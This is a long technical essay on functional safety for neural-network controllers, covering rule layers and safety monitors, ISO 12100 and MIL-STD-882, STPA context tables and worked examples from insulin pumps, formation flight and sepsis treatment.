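These definitions come from the 2012 text. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists an amended version, Change 1 of 27 September 2023, as current. In a set of Defense Department slides titled *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) link that change to a plan for reducing civilian harm. They also report that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A successor, MIL-STD-882F, would follow only if a joint working group recommended it and the department's standardization council approved it.

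The main reference for industrial machines is ISO 12100, which sets out a three-step method. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), an identical adoption of the 2010 edition, puts inherently safe design first, safeguarding second and information for the user third. Inherently safe design changes the machine itself, without guards or protective devices, to eliminate a hazard or reduce its risk. Safeguarding is for hazards that designers cannot reasonably eliminate and for risks that design alone cannot reduce enough. Designers can eliminate a hazard only in the first step, as the component maker IDEC points out in a summary of the method.

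ISO (2003) explained this order in an earlier edition. Measures inherent to a machine are likely to remain effective, whereas experience had shown that "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated". If the power fails or a technician disconnects the sensor, the liquid is still harmless, but the inflow rule stops working unless the designers have provided for that event.

A rule layer closely resembles what ISO calls a limiting device, which prevents a machine from exceeding a designed limit, such as a pressure or movement limit. ISO classes limiting devices as safeguards, but the 2010 edition also has a subclause on control systems under inherently safe design. A manufacturer could argue that a rule layer is part of the control system and so belongs in the first step. The layer would then rank higher, but it still wouldn't count as eliminating the hazard, because inherently safe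 design includes measures that only reduce risk.

The draft revision of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (October 2025), weakens even this argument by moving the requirements for control systems to the clause on safeguarding. ISO also writes that all products and systems include hazards and therefore some residual risk, meaning risk that remains after the protective measures. This rules out a machine with no risk, but it does not prevent designers from eliminating a particular hazard.

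A rule layer can still be a reasonable choice despite its low rank, because the hazard often comes from what makes the machine useful. A car has to move, for example, and a moving car can hit someone. ISO asks designers to consider the machine's ability to perform its function, second only to safety, and the Department of Defense accepts that cost, schedule and performance can limit how far a program reduces a risk it cannot eliminate.

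Designers can still use the higher steps for part of the problem. If a delivery robot's motor cannot drive it faster than 6 km/h, the robot has one twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 km/h. A drug pump can use a cartridge that holds less than a dangerous dose, so even emptying it at once would not cause an overdose. The rule layer then has fewer and less severe hazards to handle.

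### What counts as the hazard

Part of the disagreement over elimination comes from the definition of a hazard. ISO defines one as a "potential source of harm" and includes sources that are always present during normal use, such as moving parts. By this definition, the hazard in the workshop is the corrosive liquid itself, so no rule about inflow can eliminate it.

The claim that a rule layer eliminates a hazard is stronger if the hazard is a state, such as an overfull tank. A layer that always keeps the level below 100 litres would prevent this state. But elimination requires that the state *cannot* occur, and a tank may never have overflowed because its sensor and valve have not yet failed. ISO tells designers to assume that any hazard present on a machine will eventually lead to harm if they take no protective measures.

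According to ISO's 2025 draft, a cybersecurity breach can start a hazardous event but does not introduce a new hazard, because the dangerous motion or substance was already there. Applying the same reasoning to neural networks suggests that a faulty output is a new way to set off an existing hazard. A rule layer can block this trigger, but others remain, such as a jammed valve or a burst pipe.

### The argument for elimination in five premises

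A defender of the rule layer can still try to show that it stops every hazardous output. The argument needs five premises:

1. Engineers can write every hazard of concern as a condition on the measured state and the network's output.
2. The rule table contains all of these conditions.
3. The layer receives the true state.
4. A safe output always exists, and the layer can impose it in time.
5. The layer does what its table specifies, and nothing can bypass it.

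As before, let x be the measured state and S(x) the permitted set. Let z be the actual state, H(z) the set of commands that would create or worsen a hazard in that state, and w the command that reaches the machine. The output claim is that w is never in H(z).

Premise 5 ensures that w comes from S(x). Premise 4 makes this possible, provided "always exists" means that the permitted set is never empty. In Katz's deadlock, it was empty. Premise 4 also ensures that the command takes effect soon enough. By premise 3, x and z agree on everything the rules refer to, so w also belongs to S(z). By premises 1 and 2, the table excludes every hazardous command, so S(z) and H(z) share no commands. Therefore w is not in H(z), and the output claim follows.

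For example, if the tank holds 92 litres and the reading is accurate, any inflow above 8 litres a second is hazardous because it would take the level past 100 litres within one cycle. The table permits at most 3 litres a second, so no permitted inflow is hazardous. The gap of 5 litres a second comes from the safety margin, which also allows premise 3 to be slightly false without harm.

The argument is valid, so any objection must dispute one of its five premises. Some hazards may have no usable description, the analysis may overlook others, a sensor may be wrong, a car on ice may have no safe option left, and the layer's own software may fail. An engineer who is 99% confident in each premise may be as little as 95% confident that all five are true, because the five 1% doubts could add up. These percentages describe how well the evidence supports the premises, so 95% doesn't mean that the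 layer fails once in every 20 demands.

The table claim needs much less, since it follows from premise 5 and a permitted set that is never empty. If engineers feed the layer thousands of forbidden outputs and it blocks every one, the test is therefore good evidence for the table claim, but it is no evidence that the table is complete or that the sensors will be accurate in service.

The hazard claim does not follow even if all five premises hold. Suppose the 100-litre tank holds 95 litres, the reading is exact, and the layer has closed the inlet valve. A leaking pipe overhead adds a tenth of a litre each second, so the tank is full after 50 seconds and then overflows. Closing the valve was the best available action, so no hazardous output reached it, but the leak still caused the hazard.

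The defender could strengthen the premises by extending the table to cover leaks and giving the layer control of a drain large enough to deal with them. If the premises then held for every possible cause, the level would never pass 100 litres. For the people in the workshop, this would be as good as elimination, but only while the sensor, the computer and the drain valve all worked. The corrosive liquid would still be there, and a failure of any one of these parts at the wrong moment could spill it.

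Elimination by design has conditions too. A supplier could deliver the wrong liquid, or someone could replace the small inlet valve with a larger one. The 2003 edition of ISO's standard describes inherent measures as only "likely" to remain effective. With a harmless liquid, though, no part has to detect anything or act in time, and the hazard returns only if someone changes the system, which should prompt a new risk assessment. A rule layer, by contrast, has to succeed every time the network produces a hazardous output. The drained tank is an intermediate case because nothing has to measure the level or make a decision, but the drain has to be clear when the liquid reaches it.

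### What standards accept

A developer who uses a rule layer as mitigation still has to persuade an assessor that the remaining risk is acceptable. Conventional standards offer limited help with the network itself. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British professional body, explains that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system behaves deterministically and safely across all its functions. Developers build AI using very different methods from those the standards recommend. The guide concludes that there is a gap in showing that AI complies with accepted good practice, which developers will need alternative safety arguments to fill.

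A rule layer can supply such an argument because conventional methods work for the layer even where they fail for the network. IEC 61508 took this approach with the safety bag, and the ASTM practice on run-time assurance takes it for aircraft. In both cases, the developer earns credit for the supervising component and its independence, and little or no credit for the network's accuracy. The safety case then depends heavily on the five premises.

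The IET wrote its guide to supplement IEC 61508 and its industry-specific versions. It reports no consensus yet on how to handle the phases of an AI system's life cycle, and warns that following the guide may not be enough to comply with the law.

ISO's 2025 draft brings AI into the risk assessment of machinery. Designers would have to consider limits on the use of AI, such as the type of data used to train it, and the draft refers them to ISO/IEC TR 5469 for more information. When identifying hazards, they would also have to consider AI whose behaviour changes by itself. This matters for a rule layer because its table has to cover any new states that a network reaches as it keeps learning.

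The revision is running late. In December 2025 the testing company Intertek (2025) thought the text could reach its final draft stage in 2026 if all went well. Instead, ISO prepared a third draft for comment. BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026) lists that draft with a date of 20 July, and voting on it closed on 15 September, according to the Italian trade site Certifico. The 2010 edition, including its subclause on control systems under inherently safe design, stays in force until the new one appears.

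The delay has legal consequences in the European Union, where a new Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, starts to apply on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers normally show compliance with such a law by following harmonised standards, which the EU has recognised for that purpose. In January 2025, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to produce standards for the regulation within a year. The consultancy IBF Solutions reads the request as covering ISO 12100, but the revision was still a draft when the deadline passed.

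Certifico notes that the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is not harmonised under the new regulation and does not cover all of its safety requirements. It warns that the regulation may take effect without any general machinery standard to support it. In that case, a manufacturer with a supervised network could still use ISO 12100 to organise the risk assessment, but would have to show separately that the machine meets the regulation's requirements.

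## Deriving the rule table from a hazard analysis

The tank in the previous sections has one hazard, one command and one measured quantity, so its rule is easy to find. Most machines have several hazards, and an action that prevents one can cause another. Engineers therefore derive the rule table in steps. They first list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that can lead to those losses, and the commands the network can give. They then work out in which states each command is hazardous, write a rule for every hazardous combination of command and state, set its threshold, and check the table for gaps and contradictions. The first two premises of the argument for elimination are that engineers can write every hazard as a condition and that the table contains them all. Whether these premises hold depends on how well the engineers carry out these steps.

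### Hazardous commands without a failed part

The main method is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, contrasts it with fault tree analysis. In a fault tree, analysts start from an unwanted event, such as a burst hot-water tank, and work back to the component failures that would cause it, such as a relief valve and a temperature device failing together. Thomas objects that fault tree analysis overlooks flawed requirements, which lie behind most software-related accidents. The same objection applies to neural networks, because a network can give a hazardous output even when every part works and the software computes exactly what its weights specify.

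STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

1. The controller does not give the command when safety requires it.
2. The controller gives the command when it is unsafe.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
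4. The command stops too soon or continues too long.

Thomas calls the results hazardous control actions. Later works usually call them unsafe control actions, as Leveson and Thomas do in *STPA Handbook* (2018).

### Context tables

Thomas's example is an automatic controller for train doors. He lists three hazards: the doors close on someone in the doorway, the doors open while the train is moving or not aligned with a platform, or people cannot get out in an emergency. These hazards determine which facts the controller needs to know. It must know whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether there is an emergency and whether the doorway is clear. A context is one combination of these facts, and a context table crosses contexts with commands. For the command to open the doors, Thomas's answers come to this:

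| Train | Emergency | At platform | Hazardous to open? | Hazardous not to open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Either | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Either | Yes, assuming passengers can escape to another car | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Only if too late | Yes |
| Stopped | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | Yes | No | Only if someone is in the doorway |

Each "yes" becomes a rule. The first row gives "do not open the doors while the train is moving", which a rule layer can enforce with a veto. The third row gives "open the doors if the train has stopped and there is an emergency", which requires an override. Where neither opening nor waiting is hazardous, the layer passes the network's output through unchanged.

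Thomas also expresses this step in logic. In simplified notation, let P(a, c) be true if giving command a in context c causes a hazard, and N(a, c) be true if withholding it does. The table must forbid a wherever P(a, c) is true and require it wherever N(a, c) is true. If both are true, no rule can prevent a hazard. Software can find all such conflicts, but engineers have to resolve them. During a fire on a moving train, for instance, passengers might fall out if the doors open and be trapped if they stay closed. Thomas suggests resolving this outside the door controller, by giving passengers a way to walk through to the next car. Keeping the doors closed is then no longer hazardous, so the conflict disappears. He uses a similar check for commands that a safety rule forbids but that the system needs in order to do its job.

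These checks depend on the answers in the cells being correct. Suppose a train has stopped short of the platform, there is no emergency, and someone is standing in the doorway as the doors close. Thomas marks opening the doors as hazardous and not opening them as harmless, whether or not the doorway is clear. But the doors could close on that person, which is the first hazard he identifies. Unless something else stops the doors, both choices are hazardous, and the software would miss this conflict because the cell for not opening them is wrong.

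A program can also generate the table. Given the hazards, commands, variables and their possible values, it lists every combination, and engineers strike out the harmless ones. Thomas argues that they never have to add a hazardous combination because the list already includes all of them, but this is true only for the commands and variables they started with. He reports that applying the approach to spacecraft, air transport and missile defence uncovered safety-critical requirements that normal development had missed. That is a good reason to use it, though engineers can't tell from this result how many requirements remain undiscovered.

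### A teaching example: an insulin pump

This example is simplified for teaching, and its numbers are not medical guidance. A neural network controls an insulin pump for someone with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. The losses are harm from low glucose, such as seizures, unconsciousness or death, and harm from high glucose, such as eye damage. The two hazards are too much insulin in the body for the glucose present (H1) and too little (H2).

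Every five minutes, the network chooses to stop, decrease, keep or increase the flow of insulin. The engineers describe the patient's state with three facts:

- glucose, which is below 70, between 70 and 180, or above 180 mg/dL;
- its trend, which is falling, steady or rising;
- active insulin, meaning insulin that the pump has delivered but that has yet to take effect, which is low or high.

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 contexts and, with four actions, 72 cells. The pump always carries out exactly one of the four actions, so withholding one means giving another. Each cell therefore only has to record whether an action is hazardous if given. Five of the 18 rows might look like this, if the pump is running at its usual rate:

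| Glucose | Trend | Active insulin | Stop | Decrease | Keep | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Falling | High | Safe | H1 | H1 | H1 |
| 70 to 180 | Falling | High | Safe | Depends | Depends | H1 |
| 70 to 180 | Steady | Low | H2 if prolonged | H2 if prolonged | Safe | H1 if prolonged |
| Above 180 | Rising | Low | H2 | H2 | H2 | Safe |
| Above 180 | Rising | High | H2 | H2 | H2 | H1 |

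In the first row, the layer must clearly stop the pump whatever the network outputs, because glucose is already too low and still falling, and more insulin has yet to act.

The second row needs a margin. At 170 mg/dL and falling slowly, keeping the current flow does no harm, but at 75 and falling fast it does. Suppose glucose falls at r mg/dL per minute and goes on falling at that rate for t minutes after the pump stops, because insulin already in the body is still working. If the sensor can read up to e mg/dL too high, the layer has to stop the pump once the reading falls to

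70 + rt + e.

With t at 30 minutes and e at 10 mg/dL, the threshold is 140 mg/dL when glucose falls by 2 mg/dL per minute and 95 mg/dL when it falls by 0.5. A single threshold of 140 would cover both cases but cause false interventions. At a reading of 120 with the slower fall, the layer would stop the pump even though glucose would get no lower than 95 with the largest sensor error.

In the third row, no action is harmful if it lasts only five minutes, but most are if the network repeats them for hours. The layer needs a timer to limit how long an action can be repeated, because the current reading doesn't show how long the pump has been off.

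The last row contains a contradiction, because every action is hazardous. Glucose is high and rising, so less insulin or the same amount could leave it too high. But a lot of insulin has yet to act, so adding more could make glucose too low a few hours later. Part of the problem is that "high" active insulin is too coarse a description. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL and two units are active. If glucose is 240 mg/dL, the active insulin should bring it down to 140, and two more units would take it to 40. If glucose is 350, the active insulin would bring it down only to 250, so the patient needs more. The engineers can therefore split the context by predicted glucose, requiring a limited increase in insulin when the prediction is above 180 and forbidding any increase otherwise.

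If the patient has just eaten a meal of unknown size, the prediction is unreliable and the conflict returns. The engineers could give priority to avoiding low glucose, which can make a sleeping patient unconscious before morning, and have the machine sound an alarm for the high reading. They could also equip the machine with glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, so that a mistaken dose of insulin would be easier to correct.

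The table also assumes that the pump is running, but the layer may have just stopped it under the first rule. If glucose then recovers and becomes steady, the third row marks "keep" as safe, although leaving the pump stopped will eventually lead to H2. Adding the pump's state, running or stopped, doubles the table to 36 contexts and 144 cells. Engineers can find such gaps by checking that each action means the same thing in every context.

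### Thresholds learned from simulated faults

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, derived rules in a similar way but used a computer to set the thresholds. An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that links them. They tested their monitor with two conventional software controllers, one of them the open-source OpenAPS. Because the monitor reads only sensor values and commands, it could also supervise a neural-network controller.

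Their twelve rules use the same four actions as the teaching example. The contexts combine glucose relative to a target, the glucose trend, the amount of active insulin and its trend. One rule forbids decreasing insulin if glucose is above target and rising while active insulin is falling and below a threshold β₁. Another requires the pump to stop whenever glucose falls below a separate threshold. Clinicians and analysts choose the form of each rule, but they don't have to know the thresholds.

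As long as the threshold for stopping the pump is below the glucose target, the rules leave at least one action available in every context, so they do not contradict each other. But they have gaps. Ten of the twelve apply only while glucose is rising or falling, so no rule forbids decreasing insulin when glucose is steady and far above target. No rule forbids increasing insulin while glucose is above target either, however much insulin is already active. Designers would have to fill these gaps or justify leaving them.

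To find the thresholds, Zhou and colleagues introduced faults into the controller in simulation and collected the runs that ended in a hazard. For each run they calculated r, the distance by which the measured value lies inside the rule's condition. If r is negative, the rule misses that hazard. If r is large, the condition is looser than it needs to be and may catch safe cases too. The optimisation therefore minimises the average of

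e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r)),

which penalises misses more heavily. A value 2 units outside the condition costs about 5.4, and one 2 units inside costs about 1.2. The resulting thresholds fit closely around the hazards in the simulations. This reduces false interventions, but it leaves little safety margin for a hazard unlike those in the data.

The tests used ten virtual patients on each of two simulators. Each run simulated a night without meals or exercise in 150 five-minute steps. In each run, one temporary fault set a controller variable to zero, froze it, pushed it to its highest or lowest value, or added an error to it. Each patient had 882 such runs. About 34% of the runs ended in a hazard on one simulator and 39% on the other, although OpenAPS has safety features of its own.

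On the first simulator, learning the thresholds reduced missed hazards from 21% to below 1%. On the second, misses rose from below 1% to 2%, but false alarms fell from 5% to below 1%. These rates are per reading. Over a whole night, the monitor gave at least one false alarm in roughly 10 to 12% of the runs without a hazard.

The thresholds did not transfer well between patients. Zhou and colleagues learned thresholds from 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. For the three patients whose results they list, the monitor missed between 21% and 28% of hazards, compared with at most 2% when it used thresholds from the patient's own data. A real device would therefore need several days of data from its user, or a good simulation of that user, before its rules were accurate. Simulated faults in the training data also mattered, since the monitor gave no alert in 9% of the hazardous runs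 when its thresholds came from fault-free data.

Detecting hazards was much easier than preventing them. The monitor raised the alarm an average of about two hours before a hazard, but its interventions prevented only 54% of hazards and caused eight new ones. A neural-network monitor with the same interventions prevented 39% and caused 177 new hazards, because it gave more false alarms. Zhou and colleagues blame the limited prevention on the insulin pump being the only means of correction. The gap in the rules may also have contributed, since a faulty controller can deliver too much insulin while glucose is above target, and no rule intervenes until glucose falls below target. The interventions were also crude, delivering no insulin when the monitor predicted low glucose and a fixed maximum when it predicted high glucose. These results assume correct sensor readings, and no human patient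 took part.

### Finding the response by model checking

Zhou and colleagues derived the conditions of their rules from the hazard analysis but fixed the responses in advance. The Safety Monitoring Framework, or SMOF, also derives the responses. LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, developed it for autonomous robots.

The process starts with a variant of HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the chemical industry. A team goes through the intended behaviour of a system and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "late" to each part of it. For the insulin pump, the team would use "more" to ask what happens if the pump delivers more than intended, and "late" to ask what happens if a dose arrives late. This is a quick way to find deviations, but it assumes that the team knows what the right behaviour would be. The car in the first section brakes too late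 on ice even though it behaves as its designers intended. STPA looks at the effect of a command in a context, so it depends less on whether the team has stated the intended behaviour correctly.

The engineers extract safety invariants, conditions that must always hold, from the list of hazards. *Case Study Report* describes this step for an industrial robot. The engineers then model the variables in each invariant and the interventions available to the monitor. *SMOF* (Masson, 2016) gives the example of a moving platform with an arm. The platform's speed has three ranges, 0, 1 and 2, and the arm has two positions, which can be read as folded and extended. The catastrophic state is the top speed range with the arm extended. The monitor can brake, or lock the arm if it is still folded.

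The model has six states, one of which is catastrophic. If speed changes by at most one range per step and the arm can move in the same step, the system can reach the catastrophic state from three others: medium speed with the arm extended, top speed with the arm folded, and medium speed with the arm folded. LAAS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* calls these alert states, because the system must pass through one of them before it violates the invariant. The monitor acts in these states, which provides a safety margin before any harm is possible.

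In the first alert state only the brake helps, because the arm is already extended. In the second, locking the arm is enough. In the third, where the platform moves at medium speed with the arm folded, either would work. But braking there would prevent the platform from ever reaching its top speed, even with the arm folded, whereas locking the arm keeps all five safe states reachable. A set of rules that keeps the useful states reachable is called permissive. SMOF searches for rules that are both safe and permissive, because safety alone would allow a monitor that never lets the robot move.

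The software tries combinations of alert states and interventions and drops a whole group of combinations once it finds that none of them can succeed. It tests each candidate with NuSMV, a model checker that explores every state the model can reach. This proves that the rules keep the invariant in the model. A context table provides no such proof, because people judge its cells one at a time and may not notice when a series of seemingly harmless steps leads to a hazard. But SMOF's proof covers only the variables in the model and assumes that the interventions work as described. If the platform takes longer to brake on a wet floor than the model allows, the proof doesn't apply.

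### Dividing the hazards among several safeguards

Not every hazard in an analysis has to become a rule. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test of a supervised neural network. They describe it as the first such analysis of a neural controller with run-time assurance. The network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a human pilot. A rule layer would correct the network's commands, and a safety pilot on board the wingman could take over at any time.

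Hobbs and colleagues list five kinds of accident, from injury to a failed mission, and six hazards. The rule layer deals directly with two of the hazards, and must correct any command that would bring the aircraft too close to another or take it out of the approved airspace. A separate monitor checks quantities such as speed and angle of attack, and hands control to the safety pilot if any goes out of range.

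The remaining conditions are harder to write as strict rules. Briefly crossing the lead aircraft's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engines, may be harmless, but staying in it can cause a loss of control. Hobbs and colleagues call such conditions soft safety constraints. They use them to shape the network's training and rely on the pilot to intervene if the network violates them. This is reasonable for a test with a pilot on board. Without one, nobody would be watching for the hazard, so the designers would have to extend the rule layer or find another safeguard.

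The analysis also shows why a rule's threshold cannot simply be the point at which the hazard begins. An aircraft exactly at the minimum distance from the leader has not yet violated the rule, but if it is closing fast, it can't avoid doing so. Suppose the minimum distance is 500 feet, the wingman is closing at 50 feet per second, and it can reduce that speed by 5 feet per second every second. It needs 50²/(2 × 5) = 250 feet to stop closing, so the layer must act at 750 feet. In general, for a distance d, closing speed v and deceleration a, the spare distance is

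h = d − 500 − v²/(2a),

and the layer must keep h from becoming negative. Hobbs and colleagues do this by limiting how fast h may shrink. If the limit is a tenth of h per second, the aircraft may use up 10 feet of spare distance per second when it has 100 feet left, and none when it has none. If the network's command breaks any such condition, the layer limits it to the nearest one that satisfies them all.

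Besides producing rules, STPA revealed that the crew might have to change the airspace boundary during flight, so the system needs to check that the aircraft is far enough inside the new boundary before the network takes control. Hobbs and colleagues treated the layer's own output as a potentially hazardous command and considered what would happen if it came late, used feet per second where the aircraft expected knots, or relied on a wrong position report.

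The analysis left the most important numbers open. Hobbs and colleagues ask how much buffer the layer needs to keep the other monitor from repeatedly ending the test, and they leave the acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms to the design stage. Their requirement that the layer "shall only activate when necessary" can't be tested until someone sets those rates.

### Fuzzy rules in a gas-turbine controller

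Engineers can also use a hazard analysis to constrain the network itself. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) does this for a network that adapts as a jet engine wears. The network represents what it has learned as fuzzy rules, which engineers can read, unlike the weights of an ordinary network. A rule might be, for instance, "if the speed is high and the temperature is rising, reduce the fuel flow slightly". A speed can count as "high" to any degree between 0 and 1, so the output changes gradually.

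In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, Kurd and Kelly (2007) turn safety requirements from the hazard analysis into constraints on the network, which can then learn only within them. In the aero-engine version, the main hazard is engine surge, in which violent pressure pulsations run through the engine and can destroy it. The evidence for this version comes from a simulated engine. Because the constraints are part of the network and not a separate layer, they lack the independence of a safety bag.

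A later paper by Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control*, describes a limit of this approach, which is that fixed bounds can become invalid when conditions change. In its example, the engine keeps a surge margin (its distance from instability) of 6.6% in normal flight. If the aircraft needs full thrust to avoid a collision, a margin of 1% may be acceptable, and so may far hotter turbine blades. Enforcing the 6.6% margin in that situation would protect the engine but could lose the aircraft. Engineers could add "collision imminent" to the context table, but only if they anticipated it and the system could detect it.

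Kurd and colleagues also call such low-level bounds impractical to determine for controllers with several inputs. The size of context tables suggests why. Ten inputs with three values each produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 contexts, and four possible actions per context bring the table to 236,196 cells. Engineers can shrink the table by merging rows that differ only in a variable that has no effect, but they first have to establish that it has none. An engine also has several controllers that affect each other, so engineers can't analyse one in isolation.

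As a remedy, Kurd and colleagues propose a system, so far only a concept, that reassesses the risks during flight and sets new bounds for the controllers. It would need an accurate model of the engine to predict the effect of each change, and they acknowledge that errors in this model could introduce new risks. Because the bounds would change during flight, they would no longer be a short list of rules that an assessor can review before the engine enters service.

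### Drafts by language models

Tables of this size give engineers a reason to automate more of the work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes software in which a large language model generates unsafe control actions, the scenarios that could cause them, and the links between the parts of the analysis. The idea is that STPA suits such models because engineers can supply the whole system description as input. By taking over repetitive work, the software may also make the results more consistent and let safety engineers focus on the rest.

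An ordinary program can list every cell of a context table, so this step does not need a language model. A language model could help judge the cells or suggest variables, but a mistake in either step can leave a hazard without a rule. The completeness of a draft therefore matters more than the share of its entries that are correct. If experts mark 100 cells as hazardous and a draft contains 95 of them and no others, every entry is correct but five rules are missing. Even a draft that contained all 100 could miss a hazard that the experts also overlooked.

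*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a drafting tool of this kind. The hazards it identifies include the tool failing to log calls to the language model, combining output from different model versions in one analysis without anyone noticing, emailing a report that still contains validation errors, and working from a system description that someone has tampered with. Each hazard leads to a constraint on the tool, such as a requirement to log every call. With such constraints, a reviewer can trace a rule back to the model version and system description behind it, but still has to decide whether the rule is right.

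## Hazards that the rule table does not describe

A rule table can fail to cover a hazard for two reasons. If nobody thought of the hazard, premise 2 of the argument for elimination is false, because the table lacks a condition it should contain. If engineers know about the hazard but can't express it as a condition on the measured state and the network's output, premise 1 is false. More analysis may uncover an overlooked hazard, but it doesn't help with a known hazard that engineers can't express as a rule.

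### Hazards that nobody listed

*The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives a reason to expect omissions. Autonomous systems work in complex, changing settings that they can only partly observe, and they pursue goals that people can only partly define. A person driving from York to London fills in the missing details on the way, but the developers of a self-driving car have to supply them, including ones that no driver ever needed to put into words. Most drivers would stop at a flooded underpass even if no instructor had mentioned one. If the car's context table has no column for the depth of water on the road, the car may drive in even though engineers judged every cell correctly.

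Gaps in scientific knowledge also cause omissions. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) analyses a neural network that helps doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The network recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and a doctor makes the final decision. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant used a variant of HAZOP to search for hazards in vasopressor delivery. They found six: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a sudden change between consecutive doses, and a delay.

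The method also has a guide word "early", but the team left it out because clinical researchers have not settled whether earlier treatment is better. If early treatment harms some patients, a rule table based on this analysis will have no rule against it.

### Sequences of permitted outputs

Some outputs are safe one at a time but harmful in sequence. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found this problem when they retrained a previously published sepsis network. The network considered only the patient's current condition, so its recommendation could jump from no vasopressor to the highest dose in one step. Clinicians change the dose gradually. A sudden rise can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a sudden drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure because the body clears norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within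 minutes. A rule that checks each dose separately would permit both the zero dose and the highest one.

In the records of 2,160 patients, clinicians had changed the dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute in a single step for 60 patients, or 3%. The network would have done so for 756, or 35%. Jia and colleagues then added the change from the previous dose to the network's inputs and penalised large changes during training. The retrained network would have changed the dose by more than 0.75 in a single step for 170 patients, or 8%. Both networks were tested only on past records and were not used to treat these patients.

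A rule layer could enforce a bound that training only encourages. If d(t) is the dose at step t, the rule

|d(t) − d(t − 1)| ≤ 0.75

prevents every larger jump, and the layer only has to remember one previous dose. But some of the 60 patients may have needed the large change that their clinicians ordered, and the rule would have blocked it. The rule also permits a dose that rises from 0 to 0.27 and then to 0.786. Neither step exceeds 0.75, although together they raise the dose by more than the rule allows in one step. If that rise is also too fast, the layer has to remember two earlier doses, and a slower rise requires a longer memory.

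Engineers can therefore include a sequence in the state if they know what to store, such as the previous dose, a running total or the insulin pump's timer. Premise 1 then still holds, but premise 2 becomes harder to satisfy because someone has to work out which parts of the history matter.

### How tables grow

Each stored value adds a variable to the table. A table with n variables and k bands per variable has kⁿ contexts, because every band of one variable can occur with every combination of the others. Adding a variable multiplies the number of contexts by k, and doubling the number of bands per variable multiplies it by 2ⁿ. The table in the previous section has ten variables with three bands each, giving 59,049 contexts. With six bands per variable, it would have 60,466,176.

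The sepsis network used 47 patient features and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. With only two bands per feature, a full table would have 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) contexts and about 3.5 quadrillion cells. A reviewer who judged one cell a second would need about 110 million years.

In practice, engineers write rules that mention only a few variables. The limit on dose changes, for example, takes one line and applies whatever the patient's age or white blood cell count. But doctors do not yet know enough about sepsis to show that the omitted variables don't matter.

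Coarser bands also make a table smaller, but they cause errors. Jia and colleagues divide vasopressor doses into five bands and represent each band by its median. The second-highest band runs from 0.201 to 0.449 with a median of 0.27, and the highest from 0.45 to 1.005 with a median of 0.786. Suppose a rule layer applied the limit of 0.75 to these medians:

| Actual doses | Actual change | Change between medians | Response | Result |
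|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.786 | Block | False intervention |
| 0.201 to 1.005 | 0.804 | 0.516 | Permit | Missed hazard |

If a band contains both safe and hazardous values, designers have to choose between blocking the safe ones and permitting the hazardous ones. For instance, doctors rarely give vasopressor doses above 1.0, but the band that contains those doses starts at 0.45, so a rule against them must either block every dose from 0.45 upwards or permit the whole band. A formula that uses the exact measurement, like the one for the tank, needs no bands, but engineers have to know enough about the process to write it.

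### Harm that appears only afterwards

The team lists "wrong dose" as a hazard, but a rule can block a wrong dose only if someone can recognise it as wrong before the patient receives it, which is often impossible in sepsis. During training, the network scored +15 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −15 otherwise, with smaller scores along the way for changes in organ function and blood lactate. The main evidence about a treatment may therefore arrive three months after the treatment. That evidence also reflects a whole series of doses, and a patient who died might have died under any treatment.

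There is also no agreed threshold to write into a rule. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that doctors traditionally aimed for a mean arterial blood pressure above 65 mmHg, but it is becoming clear that no single target is appropriate. The right balance between fluids and vasopressors is in dispute too. A rule that raised the vasopressor dose whenever the pressure fell below 65 would be precise and easy to enforce, but it could be wrong for some patients.

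Clinicians can still identify dangerous extremes. *Rewards and reprimands*, a University of York blog post about making a sepsis system safer, describes how clinicians listed indisputably dangerous treatments, mainly extreme underdosing and overdosing. They didn't know the ideal dose for each patient, but they knew that more fluid harms someone who already has too much. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) likewise used expert opinion and published research to define four clinical hazards for a system called the AI Clinician, then identified a set of unsafe scenarios.

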